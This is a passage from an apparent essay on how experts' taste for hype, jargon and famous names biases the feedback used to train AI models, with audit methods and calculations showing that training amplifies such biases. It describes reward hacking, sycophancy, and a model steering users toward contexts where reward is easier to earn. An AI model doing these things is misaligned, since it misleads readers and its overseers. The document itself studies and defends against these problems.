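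Armstrong had found the opposite with management professors. Feld and colleagues point out that they used 30 whole papers edited by professionals, whereas he used the concluding sections of four papers and edited them himself. They add that attitudes to plain language have changed since 1980. Theirs is the stronger study, but it made a slightly different comparison. Only four of the 22 students were native speakers of English, and the editors removed many mistakes. The editors also followed guidelines to cut needless hedges and to make sure the abstract gave the research question and main findings. An edited paper could therefore have been more correct, more complete on its first page and more confident, as well as plainer. The experiment shows that economists prefer clear writing to muddled writing, but not whether they would prefer it to the fluent, polished puffery that a language model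 would offer them.

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, also found signs that reviewers like careful editing. Researchers edited abstracts for an imaginary conference, and other experts accepted or rejected the results without knowing who had edited them. Whether a person or an AI had written the first draft made no difference to their decisions. AI drafts were more likely to be accepted when their editors knew an AI had written them and made careful stylistic edits. These edits tended to replace abstract nouns and connect sentences better. But the editors chose how much to edit, so the more diligent ones may have improved other things too.

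These effects are easier to compare on the scale Goldberg and colleagues used, which is the chance that someone who saw the changed version gave a better verdict than someone who saw the original.

| Change to the text | Judges | Chance of a better verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Laureate's name instead of the novice's | Finance researchers | 78% |
| Laureate's name instead of none | Finance researchers | 71% |
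| Useless padding | Machine-learning reviewers | 64% |
| Spin | Clinicians | about 57% |
| Editing for clarity | Economists | about 56% |

The figures for names follow from the recommendations in the earlier table. Those for spin and editing are rougher because they come from average differences and assume that scores are normally distributed. The changes also differed in strength, since nearly tripling a review's length is a much cruder intervention than six hours of editing. Still, there is no evidence here that specialists like clarity enough to cancel out the other effects.

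### Whether inflated writing predicts good work

A preference for promotional words would do less harm if those words reliably indicated better work. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, looked for such a link in grant applications, including rejected ones, which Millar and colleagues didn't have. They obtained 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and about 3,200 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. In each, they counted occurrences of the 139 hype words that Millar's team had identified, which made up about 1% of a typical application.

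Applications with more promotional words were more likely to succeed. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% at the low end of the range of promotional wording to 21% at the high end, after adjusting for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants and other characteristics. Applications with more promotional words also tended to score higher on innovativeness, which Peng and colleagues measured from the reference list. A proposal scores high if it combines earlier work in ways that other researchers rarely do. The median score was about 8, and scores were 1.4 points higher for each extra percentage point of promotional words.

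The link between bold language and funding could come from reviewers who recognise good proposals or from reviewers who simply like bold language. Suppose there are 100 strong proposals and 100 weak ones, and that 60 of the strong ones use bold language but only 40 of the weak ones do, perhaps because people with good ideas feel entitled to it. One panel ignores the wording and funds 30% of the strong proposals and 10% of the weak ones. It therefore funds 22 of the 100 bold proposals and 18 of the 100 plain ones. Another panel can't tell strong from weak but likes bold language, and funds 22% of bold proposals and 18% of plain ones. A researcher who sees only the wording and the decisions can't tell these panels apart, although the first funded 30 strong proposals and 10 weak ones, while the second funded about 20 of each.

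Separating the two explanations requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reviewers. One such measure, the innovativeness score, didn't predict funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. This counts against the idea that promotional words succeed because they help reviewers recognise novelty, since reviewers who recognised and wanted novelty should have funded more of it. But the score is only a statistic about references, and promotional words might go with some other merit that reviewers do recognise, such as an important problem or a convincing plan.

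Peng and colleagues also found that applicants who used more of these words later published in journals with higher impact factors, a measure based on citations. But editors and referees choose what those journals publish, and they may share the grant reviewers' taste.

The effect on funding is also smaller than a doubling suggests. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) analysed 11,535 biomedical applications to the NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, using partly the same data. Promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in the foundation's funded applications and 0.98% in the unfunded ones, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length (about 2,800 words).

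After adjustment, each extra percentage point of promotional words multiplied the odds of funding by 1.47. Few applicants differ by that much, and an increase of one standard deviation (0.4 points) would raise the chance of funding from the foundation's average of 17.4% to a little under 20%. The applicant's record explained more of the outcome than promotional words did. Younger applicants and those asking for more money used more of these words. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the words mostly reflect real innovation, but call for experiments to find out what causes the link with funding.

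Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared promotional language in the introductions of published *Nature Communications* papers with reviewers' comments on the papers' novelty. They also measured novelty from each paper's references and used it to divide the papers into three equal groups. In the most novel third, papers with more promotional language received more favourable comments. The other two thirds showed no clear link, as one would hope if reviewers can see through empty claims. However, reviewers disagreed more about moderately novel papers that used more promotional language, so such language may still sway some reviewers when the evidence is unclear.

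This is encouraging but weak evidence. The journal had accepted every paper in the sample, so the sample excludes papers rejected because their hype annoyed reviewers, and bad papers whose hype would have persuaded less careful reviewers. One of the two measures of promotion counts any sentence that highlights a contribution, so a paper that plainly and correctly reports the first measurement of something would score as promotional, and reviewers would be right to favour it.

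A useful sign of quality can stop working when it becomes easy to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. They used a statistical detector to identify abstracts probably written with a language model's help, and measured how complex the writing was with a formula based on sentence and word length. For quality, they recorded whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

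More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language. They also found it for complexity in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, using the reviewers' scores as the measure of quality.

The signalling account explains why the link might disappear once the idiom takes almost no effort to produce, but not why it would reverse. Perhaps authors with less to say leave more of the writing to the model, or perhaps reviewers recognise its style and dislike it. Kusumegi and colleagues can't tell which, because authors chose for themselves whether to use a model and the detector makes mistakes. Their data also end in mid-2024, so they cover only early, much weaker models.

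Both measures of quality, publication and review scores, are themselves expert judgements, so the older, positive link between complexity and quality could mean that complex papers were better or that complexity impressed reviewers. The reversal matters for training either way, because a style that was a fair guide to the quality of human work can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers.

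### Auditing a panel of experts

None of these studies measures how much a particular panel of lawyers or economists favours a particular kind of puffery. A developer can measure that with an audit, which needs a few hundred judgements and some careful editing.

The developer first needs to build counterfactual pairs, two versions of one text that agree in substance and differ in a single feature. The two reports on school quizzes near the beginning are unsuitable because the inflated one adds a laureate, a university, jargon and exaggeration at once, so a preference for it would not show which of them the experts liked. To test jargon, the developer could start from the plain report and change only "quiz" to "assessment instance" and "pupils" to "learners". To test status, the developer could show the experts the same report with and without the laureate. The texts should resemble those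 the panel will judge in the real project.

Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) wrote guidelines in *Hype or not?* for deciding whether a promotional adjective is used as hype, and found that the guidelines help people label candidate words reliably. Replacing hype words automatically is riskier. Peng and colleagues replaced each hype word with a random neutral synonym to see how a language model's estimate of positive sentiment changed. In one of their examples, "a revolutionary innovation" becomes "a different innovation". An expert might prefer the original only because the replacement is an odd phrase.

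Next, someone has to check that the substance is unchanged. A specialist who hasn't already seen the original can list the claims, numbers, conditions and hedges in each version. The developer then repairs or discards any pair whose lists differ. This would catch the change from "similar" to "matched" pupils if the study hadn't matched them. If the paper's author is available, it is better still to have them check the edits, as Feld and colleagues did for each paper.

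The developer then randomises which expert gets which pairs and which version appears first, since judges may favour whatever they read first. The developer should also mix in some ordinary pairs with real differences in quality, both to make the purpose harder to guess and to check whether the experts are paying attention. Afterwards, the developer can ask the experts what they thought the study was about, as Feld and colleagues did.

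The result is the skew rate, which Bharadwaj and colleagues defined for reward models and which works just as well for people:

skew rate = pairs in which the judge preferred the version with more of the feature ÷ all pairs

If experts may declare a tie, the developer can count it as half a win for each version. A rate of 50% means that the feature makes no difference on average. For puffery, even 50% is a little too high, because an inflated version takes longer to read and adds nothing. An average can also hide opposite preferences, such as those of traditionalist and reformist lawyers, so each expert's rate is worth checking too.

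How many pairs does this take? Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true skew rate of 60%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true rate is 50%. The standard formula multiplies the expected spread of the results in each case by a constant, 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

If the experts then chose the inflated version in 116 of 194 pairs, the skew rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. Smaller effects take far more pairs to detect, about 783 for a rate of 55% compared with 47 for a rate of 70%.

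These numbers assume independent judgements. A developer who collects all 194 from one lawyer learns her taste rather than the profession's. Having 194 lawyers judge the same pair shows only their view of one text, which is the main limitation of the experiment with Smith and Inoua. If each expert judges ten different pairs, and the correlation between two judgements by the same expert is 0.1, the developer must multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, and collect about 370 judgements instead of 194. Using more experts with fewer pairs each would reduce the number of judgements needed.

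An expert who sees both versions side by side may realise that only the jargon differs and choose the plain one on principle, while still being impressed by jargon in a text that stands alone. Goldberg, Boutron, Feld and their colleagues avoided this by showing each person only one version, but that takes many more people. A researcher would need about 250 clinicians per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of spin, and Boutron and colleagues had 150 per group.

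As a compromise, the developer can pair each version with the same rival answer. Some experts compare the plain version with the rival, others compare the inflated version with it, and the developer checks which version wins more often. This resembles the experts' task in the real project, and nobody sees the two versions together. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes about 388 comparisons for each version, four times as many in total as the side-by-side audit. A developer with a limited budget might run the cheaper audit first, bearing in mind that a rate near 50% could understate the experts' preference for inflated writing. The developer can later use the same pairs to test AI judges.

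### When the rewriting also changes clarity

Two versions of a text that pass a careful check of their substance can still differ in clarity, which experts reward for good reason. Suppose a panel likes jargon enough to add 0.4 to a text's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that it would choose the version with jargon 60% of the time if nothing else differed. But the person who added the jargon also made the sentences clumsy, and the panel deducts 0.4 for that. The two effects cancel, so the skew rate is 50% and the developer concludes that the panel has no bias. A policy trained on the panel's feedback can still learn to write jargon in smooth sentences, which gains the 0.4 for jargon without the deduction for clumsiness.

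The opposite mistake is also possible. If a panel doesn't care about jargon but dislikes clumsy sentences just as much, the skew rate will be 40%. This panel's feedback would do nothing to discourage fluent jargon, but the developer may conclude from the rate that these experts prefer plain English and see no need for precautions.

The experiments by Armstrong, Oppenheimer and Feld's team have the same problem, and other changes made in the rewriting could explain some of the apparent conflict between their results.

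One remedy is to make three versions of each text instead of two. The first is an inflated draft. For the second, an editor makes the sentences clearer but keeps the jargon, and for the third, the editor also replaces the jargon. Comparing the experts' judgements of the first and second versions tests the effect of clarity, and comparing the second and third tests the effect of jargon. To check that the edits worked, the developer can give each version to other members of the profession, time their reading and ask questions about the content, much as Martínez and colleagues tested lawyers' recall of contracts. These readers should come from the same speciality as the panel, because specialists may read a technical term faster than its plain replacement even if the term slows other readers down.

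Some puffery can't pass this check because its wording makes the text harder to follow. The developer can then record how much clarity the inflation removes in each pair and use the whole set to estimate what the skew rate would be if no clarity were lost. Both figures are worth keeping because the raw rate predicts how the panel will treat texts like those in the audit, and the adjusted rate indicates how much a policy could gain by learning to inflate its answers more skilfully than the editor did.

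## Deciding what the model should learn from the experts

An audit can show that a panel of lawyers prefers contracts with more jargon 60% of the time, but not whether a model should learn to share the preference. That depends on the target, which is what the developer wants the reward to measure, as distinct from the judgements used to estimate it. There are at least five candidates:

- the community's approval as it stands, puffery included
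- approval with the effect of style removed
- the experts' considered judgement, or the standards proper to the role the model is filling
- later results, such as whether a finding held up
- the field's norms as facts, which the model knows and applies on request but doesn't pursue as goals

### The community's approval as it stands

The simplest choice is to let the model learn whatever experts approve of. The developer then doesn't have to decide which parts of a profession's taste are mistaken, and the model also learns any wisdom that the experts can't put into words. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* defends this choice by citing David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. It treats citations as the scientific community's verdict. It defines a paper's impact as all the citations the paper can be expected to gather in the future, which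 means a field can't be wrong about a paper that it keeps citing.

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* gives this position less support than it seems to. Hume asked how one opinion of a poem could be better than another if beauty is a matter of feeling. He answered that only the opinions of critics with good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience for comparison and no prejudice should count, and he thought such critics rare. He borrowed an example from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

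The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that the standard is the consensus of qualified judges over time and across cultures, not the opinion of the critics of the day. Hume wrote that authority or prejudice can bring a bad writer into fashion for a while, and that some florid writing pleases at first but soon wearies readers. He thought learned opinion was less stable than literary taste, since one age rejects the theories of the last but goes on reading Virgil. His view is therefore hard to use in support of judging scientific merit by current approval.

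Ordinary expert feedback often fails Hume's conditions. The finance researchers showed prejudice when they treated one paper far more harshly under a novice's name than under a laureate's. The economists spent a few minutes on each paper, which left them little time to get past what Hume called the "flutter or hurry of thought" of a first reading.

Expert approval is a fair way to rank texts that people have already written. There may be no better judges than the experts, and their taste for promotional language may track something real. Grant proposals with more promotional words tended to be more innovative, and Peng and colleagues suggest that such words can help communicate the merits of complex and risky ideas. But approval works less well as a training signal, because the model is trained to produce new texts that score well.

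### What happens when a model pursues approval

Suppose that experts score texts by this rule:

score = quality + ½ × puffery

Quality and puffery are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model writes 16 texts and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, a common procedure called best-of-n sampling. How much better is the chosen text than an average one?

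The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, and the best of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores 1.97 points more than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) divides such a gain between quality and error in proportion to their variances. Quality has a variance of 1, and puffery, which counts half as much in the score, contributes a variance of 0.25, so quality accounts for 80% of the gain, or 1.58 points. The other 0.39 points come from a rise of 0.79 in puffery. If the experts had ignored puffery, quality would have risen by 1.77. The bias therefore reduces the improvement in quality by about a tenth, which many developers would accept.

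Now suppose that the experts' taste stays the same but the standard deviation of puffery triples, because a model can add puffery without effort. Half of puffery now has a variance of 2.25, and quality's share of the gain drops to 31%. The winner's quality is only 0.98 above average, while its puffery is 4.4 above average, or 1.5 of the new standard deviations.

A larger panel doesn't help, because its members share the bias. In the first case, quality rises twice as much as puffery whether the developer asks one expert or a hundred. The larger panel only selects more strongly for both.

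Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying why models flatter users by agreeing with them, but their theorem covers any behaviour. Training increases a behaviour if it tends to occur in the starting model's highest-reward answers, so optimisation amplifies a bias that is already in the reward. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the increase also depends on the share of answers with the feature multiplied by the share without it. That product is 0.25 if the model inflates half its drafts, 0.09 if it inflates a tenth of them, and zero if it never does.

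Training can also go much further than choosing among 16 drafts. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that if a feature adds c to the reward, ideal training multiplies the odds of the policy using it by e^(c/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a panel picks the version with jargon 60% of the time, jargon adds about 0.4 to the reward. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55, so a model that used jargon in half its answers would end up using it in 98% of them. Real training may not go that far. But in the paper's simulation of judges who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names, ordinary DPO raised the policy's use of the favoured kind from 50% to 96%.

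The example with 16 texts is optimistic in assuming that errors are normally distributed. With such errors, the quality of the selected text keeps rising as candidates are added. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) confirmed this in simulations with up to 65,536 candidates. But when the error followed a distribution in which enormous values are fairly common, selection produced almost no gain in true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a heavier tail than the goal, a higher score can even correspond to less of the goal among the very highest scores.

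Nobody knows which case puffery resembles. Experts would surely object to a page of pure boasting, but a reward model trained only on moderate boasting may not have learned how much they would accept.

### Approval with the effect of style removed

An obvious fix is to subtract the bonus that experts give to puffery. In the example, subtracting all of it brings the gain in quality back to 1.77. Even a rough correction helps. If puffery is easy to add and the developer estimates its weight at 0.4 when it is really 0.5, quality still rises by 1.69, compared with 0.98 without a correction. A strong argument for this approach is that it keeps the experts' knowledge and removes only a measured bias.

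Ferrara and colleagues built a training method along these lines. The developer specifies a feature, and the method estimates how much the judges favour it and keeps that preference out of the policy. In the experiment with simulated judges, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards that feature. With real judges, who preferred longer answers, it removed about half of the increase in length.

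The main objection is that style isn't separate from substance. A developer who removes the effects of vocabulary, sentence length and confident tone will also remove the experts' reward for exact terms, clear sentences and firm claims backed by strong evidence. The developer can address this by correcting only for features tested in counterfactual pairs, whose versions agree in substance, but must then think of each feature in advance. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the policy, and the method removed only part of the declared one.

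Removing puffery's effect on the reward could still leave a good deal of it in the model's writing. By default, the method leaves the policy using a feature as often as the starting model did, and a starting model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which puffery is common. A developer can set a lower rate instead, but can't work out from the experts' preferences what that rate should be.

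### Why judgements alone cannot separate values from biases

Suppose two lawyers, Ann and Ben, compare the same pairs of contracts. Ann picks the version with more jargon 69% of the time, and Ben picks it 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to a bonus for jargon of 0.8 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. Jargon may be worthless, in which case both are biased. It may be worth 0.4, in which case Ben is right and Ann overvalues it. Or it may be worth 0.8, in which case Ann is right and Ben is biased against it. All three explanations predict the same choices, so a developer can't tell which is correct by collecting more of these comparisons.

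Ferrara and colleagues proved this for any number of judges. If enough of the judges have compared the same pairs, their choices reveal how much their biases differ, but not the level of bias they share. The researchers call the choice of where to set that level "a normative decision".

The problem extends beyond this formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knew everything a person would do could work out what the person wants. (Stuart Armstrong is not the Armstrong who rewrote the management papers.) They divide a person into a set of goals and a planner, which turns the goals into actions and may make mistakes. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner would turn those goals into that behaviour, so behaviour alone can't reveal the goals. A referee who favours jargon may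 value clarity but be easily impressed, or she may value jargon and judge perfectly. She may even hate good papers but always recommend them because she is so bad at acting on her goals.

The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject it for being more complicated than the alternatives, as scientists usually do with absurd explanations. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes hardly any extra description, so the absurd account is about as simple as the sensible one. An account in which everything the referee does is exactly what she wants to do, and she never errs, is probably simpler than either. A true account would have to specify all her biases and how strong each one is.

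People nevertheless often judge one another's biases, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A developer needs such assumptions too, and can at least choose modest ones. For example, the developer could assume that a preference is more likely to be a bias if the expert disowns it when shown what caused it, or if it disappears on a second reading or when the author's name is missing. If a text is meant to inform people, it also matters whether they understand it.

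Each assumption makes a new kind of evidence relevant, such as experts' reasons, repeated ratings or readers' test results. In the formula, one reliable judge would be enough to determine the bias of everyone else on the panel. For example, if the developer had good grounds to think that Ben gives jargon exactly the credit it deserves, Ann's bias would have to be 0.4. This assumes that the judges agree about everything except the feature in question, which is probably not quite true.

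### Considered judgement and the standards of a role

The developer could aim at what experts would still say after seeing the reasons, with names removed and time to think. Hume wanted something close to this from his critics, and few experts would object if their second thoughts counted for more than their first. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) discuss the general form of this idea, which is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. They think it works when people change their minds because they have learned something.

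It works less well when circumstances have shaped what people like. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. An economist who has read dense papers for twenty years may have come to love them, and learning more about the papers may not change that. Reflection can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for one side, and other research in which the order of questions affected what people said they valued.

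Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a system that fills a particular role should instead aim to meet the standards appropriate to that role. They point out that people who compare answers for AI companies are usually judging whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful or truthful, rather than saying what they would enjoy. Their choices are evidence about a standard, and that evidence can be misleading. On this view, if a lawyer prefers a contract full of "hereinbefore", the developer can ask whether it is a better contract, one that the parties can follow and a court will enforce. Hume similarly said that we should judge a work by how well it serves its purpose, which is to instruct in the case of history and to persuade in the case of eloquence.

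People disagree about what a document is for. A funder wants a grant proposal to inform the panel, while the applicant wants it to win. It is also unclear who should decide which experts have reflected well enough. Hume's critics have raised this problem about judges of art, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If good art is what good critics admire, and good critics are those who admire good art, the definition is circular. If critics instead qualify by having fine perception and the right experience, somebody has to judge whether they have them.

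Hume replied that whether a person is experienced or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can dispute with evidence. Developers can collect this evidence more easily than he could. They can show a reviewer the same paper under different authors' names, or ask for a second rating a month later. Disagreement about purposes is harder to resolve, but it is better to state it openly than to leave it hidden in preference labels.

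### Later results

A developer could try to reward a model according to how expert texts held up later, such as whether an experiment replicated or a court upheld a contract. Such results don't depend on how impressed anyone was at the time, and they can show that a whole profession was wrong.

But results are slow and scarce, and they often measure something other than the quality of a text. A badly written contract may never reach a court, and a careful study may fail to replicate through bad luck. Results are also little help in judging wording, since a drug works equally well whether the report on it is clear or bloated. And some apparent results, such as citations, are themselves opinions from the same community that may have been impressed by inflated writing. Even *ReviewGuard*, which trained on citations, treats them as a noisy measure of attention rather than of rigour or novelty.

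A defender can accept all this and use results more sparingly, to check the experts instead of replacing them. If reviewers' scores predict replication well except when a paper has a famous author, the developer knows to discount the scores of those papers. Checking the experts takes far fewer results than training a model on results alone.

### Norms as facts

A developer can teach a model that reviewers at a funding agency expect the word "innovation" without teaching it that the word makes a proposal better. The model would learn the field's habits as facts about readers and apply them when a user asks.

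This respects the user, who may have good reason to follow a convention that nobody likes, and it matters most to people who are not established in a profession. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more papers after they began writing with language models. Depending on the archive, the increase was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names only roughly indicate who writes in a second language, and people who adopt a tool early may differ in other ways. Still, if a model refused to write in a field's idiom, people who don't already know that idiom would lose the most.

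This target doesn't specify what the model should do when nobody has asked for a particular style. Someone who asks for "a good abstract" may want a clear one or one that will get past referees. Another risk, raised by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that a system whose reward depends on context has a reason to steer people towards contexts where reward is easier to earn. If inflated prose is easier to get right than careful prose, a model might learn to suggest the journal style to users.

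These problems are reasons to combine this target with another. The most defensible combination seems to be training the model to meet the standards of the role, as experts understand them on reflection, and to treat the field's other habits as facts about the field. Removing the effect of style and checking against later results are then ways to estimate whether a text meets those standards, rather than separate targets. Experts' unadjusted approval is still useful evidence, particularly on points where an audit finds little bias.

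### Deciding feature by feature

To apply "the standards of the role" to a training set, a developer has to decide what those standards mean for particular features of a text. Four questions help with that decision.

To find out whether experts would defend a feature once somebody names it, the developer should ask about a specific passage, not a general term. Hume noticed that everyone praises simplicity and condemns "fustian" (inflated language), but that critics stop agreeing when they come to particular works. Asking lawyers whether they dislike jargon will therefore reveal very little. The developer will learn more by showing them that they chose a contract with "inter se" over the same contract with "between themselves", and asking whether the difference was a good reason.

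*Does it help a reader?* The reader here is whoever will use the text, who may be a client rather than another lawyer. The developer can test this by having such readers answer questions about each version or use it to do a task.

*Does it still predict quality when it takes no effort?* Some features help make a text good, while others only tend to accompany good writing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of length, which can accompany more informative answers. If a reward model learns to favour length, the policy will write longer answers that are no more informative. To check for this, the developer can have the model write many answers with and without the feature, and ask experts to judge only their substance. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found for complex and promotional prose suggests that results from human writing may not carry over. However,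 *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 articles in health informatics and concluded that LLM-assisted writing is not simply a marker of less serious scholarship.

A feature of the field's writing may benefit readers, or it may benefit only the writer or the profession. Asking whom it serves matters most when experts defend a feature that readers don't seem to need.

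The developer should reward features that help the intended reader, give no reward for features that only accompanied quality in human writing, and penalise features that impress people at the reader's expense. The model can still learn the penalised features as conventions.

The developer has to separate useful technical terms from inflated ones. Experts would defend "matched" in the report on school quizzes if it was accurate, but would have trouble defending "assessment instances". A model can produce both equally easily, so neither shows that it understands the subject. The developer should reward a technical term only if it adds meaning to the sentence and the reader either knows it or gets an explanation. A doctor would then need different words in a letter to a colleague than in a letter to the patient.

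A famous citation is worth including if it supports a claim or gives credit for an idea. Credit also helps readers trace where the idea came from. A simple test is whether the sentence would still need the reference if the cited author were unknown. The reference to the laureate in the inflated report on quizzes fails this test. Kusumegi and colleagues found no sign that authors who adopted language models cited more famous work, and if anything they cited slightly less famous work. But those authors weren't training a model to please reviewers, and such a model could easily find a prestigious reference for every paragraph. Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that reviewers may rely more on authors' pedigrees as good prose becomes less informative, which would increase the reward for prestige.

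Hedges are often part of a claim's meaning, even though they can look like padding. "The drug may reduce pain" makes a different claim from "the drug reduces pain", and a developer who treats every "may" as padding will train a model to overclaim. Hedges help when they vary with the evidence. If about three-quarters of the claims that a model marks as "probably" true are true, readers can learn how far to rely on the word. If the model hedges every sentence, it avoids blame for errors, but readers can't tell which claims are less certain. The developer should therefore reward claims that are as strong as the evidence supports, and penalise missing hedges as well as unnecessary ones.

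Claims of novelty are harder, because reviewers need to know what is new and applicants need to tell them. Peng and colleagues found promotional words most often in the first and last 500 words of a proposal, about one in every three sentences, where they are most likely to influence a reader's impression. Such words may help a panel member with forty proposals to read find what is new, but a specific comparison with the nearest earlier work does this just as well. The developer should therefore reward the comparison, provided it is true, and give no reward for adjectives like "groundbreaking". Applicants who want those adjectives can still ask the model for them.

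Training should neither reward nor penalise length itself. Experts gave higher ratings to reviews padded with repetition, but few would defend the padding if somebody pointed it out. If training penalised all length, the model could avoid the penalty by dropping a condition from a contract or a case from a proof. It is better to penalise only text that an editor could cut without losing anything a reader needs, and to count explanations for beginners as needed.

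### Whether this imposes an outsider's taste

Members of a profession may reasonably question whether an AI company should decide which of their habits are puffery. Outsiders do misread technical prose, and some writers have principled reasons for being difficult. Preferring plain prose is also a matter of taste. Hume thought critics could blamelessly differ in some ways, such as whether they liked concise or richly ornamented prose, and that it was an error to approve of only one style. A company whose model writes for millions of people could spread its own preference much further than any critic.

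However, a developer who leaves the experts' feedback unchanged is still making a choice, because training on it treats everything the experts share as a value. The calculation by Ferrara and colleagues shows how this can turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. Lawyers who picked the version with jargon 60% of the time could get a model that uses it 98% of the time, which they didn't ask for.

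Scientists themselves sometimes call for plain writing. Qiu and colleagues note that most guides to scientific writing discourage adjectives and adverbs, although the proposals that win grants contain slightly more promotional words. Scientists wrote much of that advice, so a developer who follows it is taking one side of a disagreement within science. The procedure also lets the experts give their opinion on each feature first and correct any edit that changes the meaning.

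Experts shouldn't always have the last say, because other people have a stake in the text. If clients can't understand a clause, that counts against it even if their lawyers unanimously defend it. This reason mostly disappears when specialists write for one another. Suppose literary scholars know exactly how two versions of an essay differ and still prefer the ornate one, and its readers follow it without trouble. The developer then has no good reason to call the ornament a bias, and should let the model learn to write that way for that audience.

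## Collecting expert judgements that depend less on style

After choosing a target, a developer still has to decide which experts to hire, what to show them and what to ask them. Each decision affects how much style influences the feedback, and each involves a trade-off.

### Whom to ask

If experts have absorbed their field's taste for puffery, a developer could ask people who haven't, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) show in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* what this could lose in judging literary prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models from 2024 received the same instructions. Judges then compared the human and AI passages without knowing which were which. The 28 writers judged one another's work as experts, and 131 college-educated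 people from an online platform served as lay judges. The majority view of three experts, or of five lay judges, decided each pair.

The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs. The lay judges preferred it in 44.0%, which is too close to half to be a clear preference. The experts also agreed with one another much more than the lay judges did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the lay judges between 0.07 and 0.22. Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, and one objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. Experts more often discussed the narrator's voice or pointed to a phrase that explained too much.

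A developer who replaced these experts with lay judges would have lost most of what the experts noticed. But the experts' agreement doesn't prove them right, since people who trained in similar programmes may share a taste. In another part of the study, the researchers trained one of the models further on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The experts then preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of 90 pairs, and the lay judges in 68.9%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the extra training removed the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to recognise AI writing. Style is also much of what fiction readers want, so the study is better evidence about what is lost without experts than about how to avoid puffery.

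For a contract or a research report, the developer can divide the judging. Specialists in the field should judge whether the claims are true and the evidence supports them, because few others can. The developer should test whether the intended readers understand the text. Experts from adjoining fields could help judge the reasoning. A statistician reading the quiz study could notice that the two groups of pupils might have differed from the start, and her career doesn't depend on sounding like an education researcher. But terms she half knows may easily impress her, so the developer should audit her judgements the same way as the specialists'.

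Dividing the work also saves money, because experts don't spend paid time on questions their clients could answer. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality. At that rate, three opinions on each of 1,000 pairs would cost $22,500. Lawyers who charge $400 an hour and spend 15 minutes on each pair of contracts would cost $300,000 for the same number of opinions.

### What to hide

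Experts judged the same finance paper very differently depending on whether it carried a laureate's name or a novice's, so the developer should remove authors' names. Being told whether a person or a machine wrote a text also affects judges. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had the language model GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 AI judges which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

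| Labels | People choosing the AI version | AI judges choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

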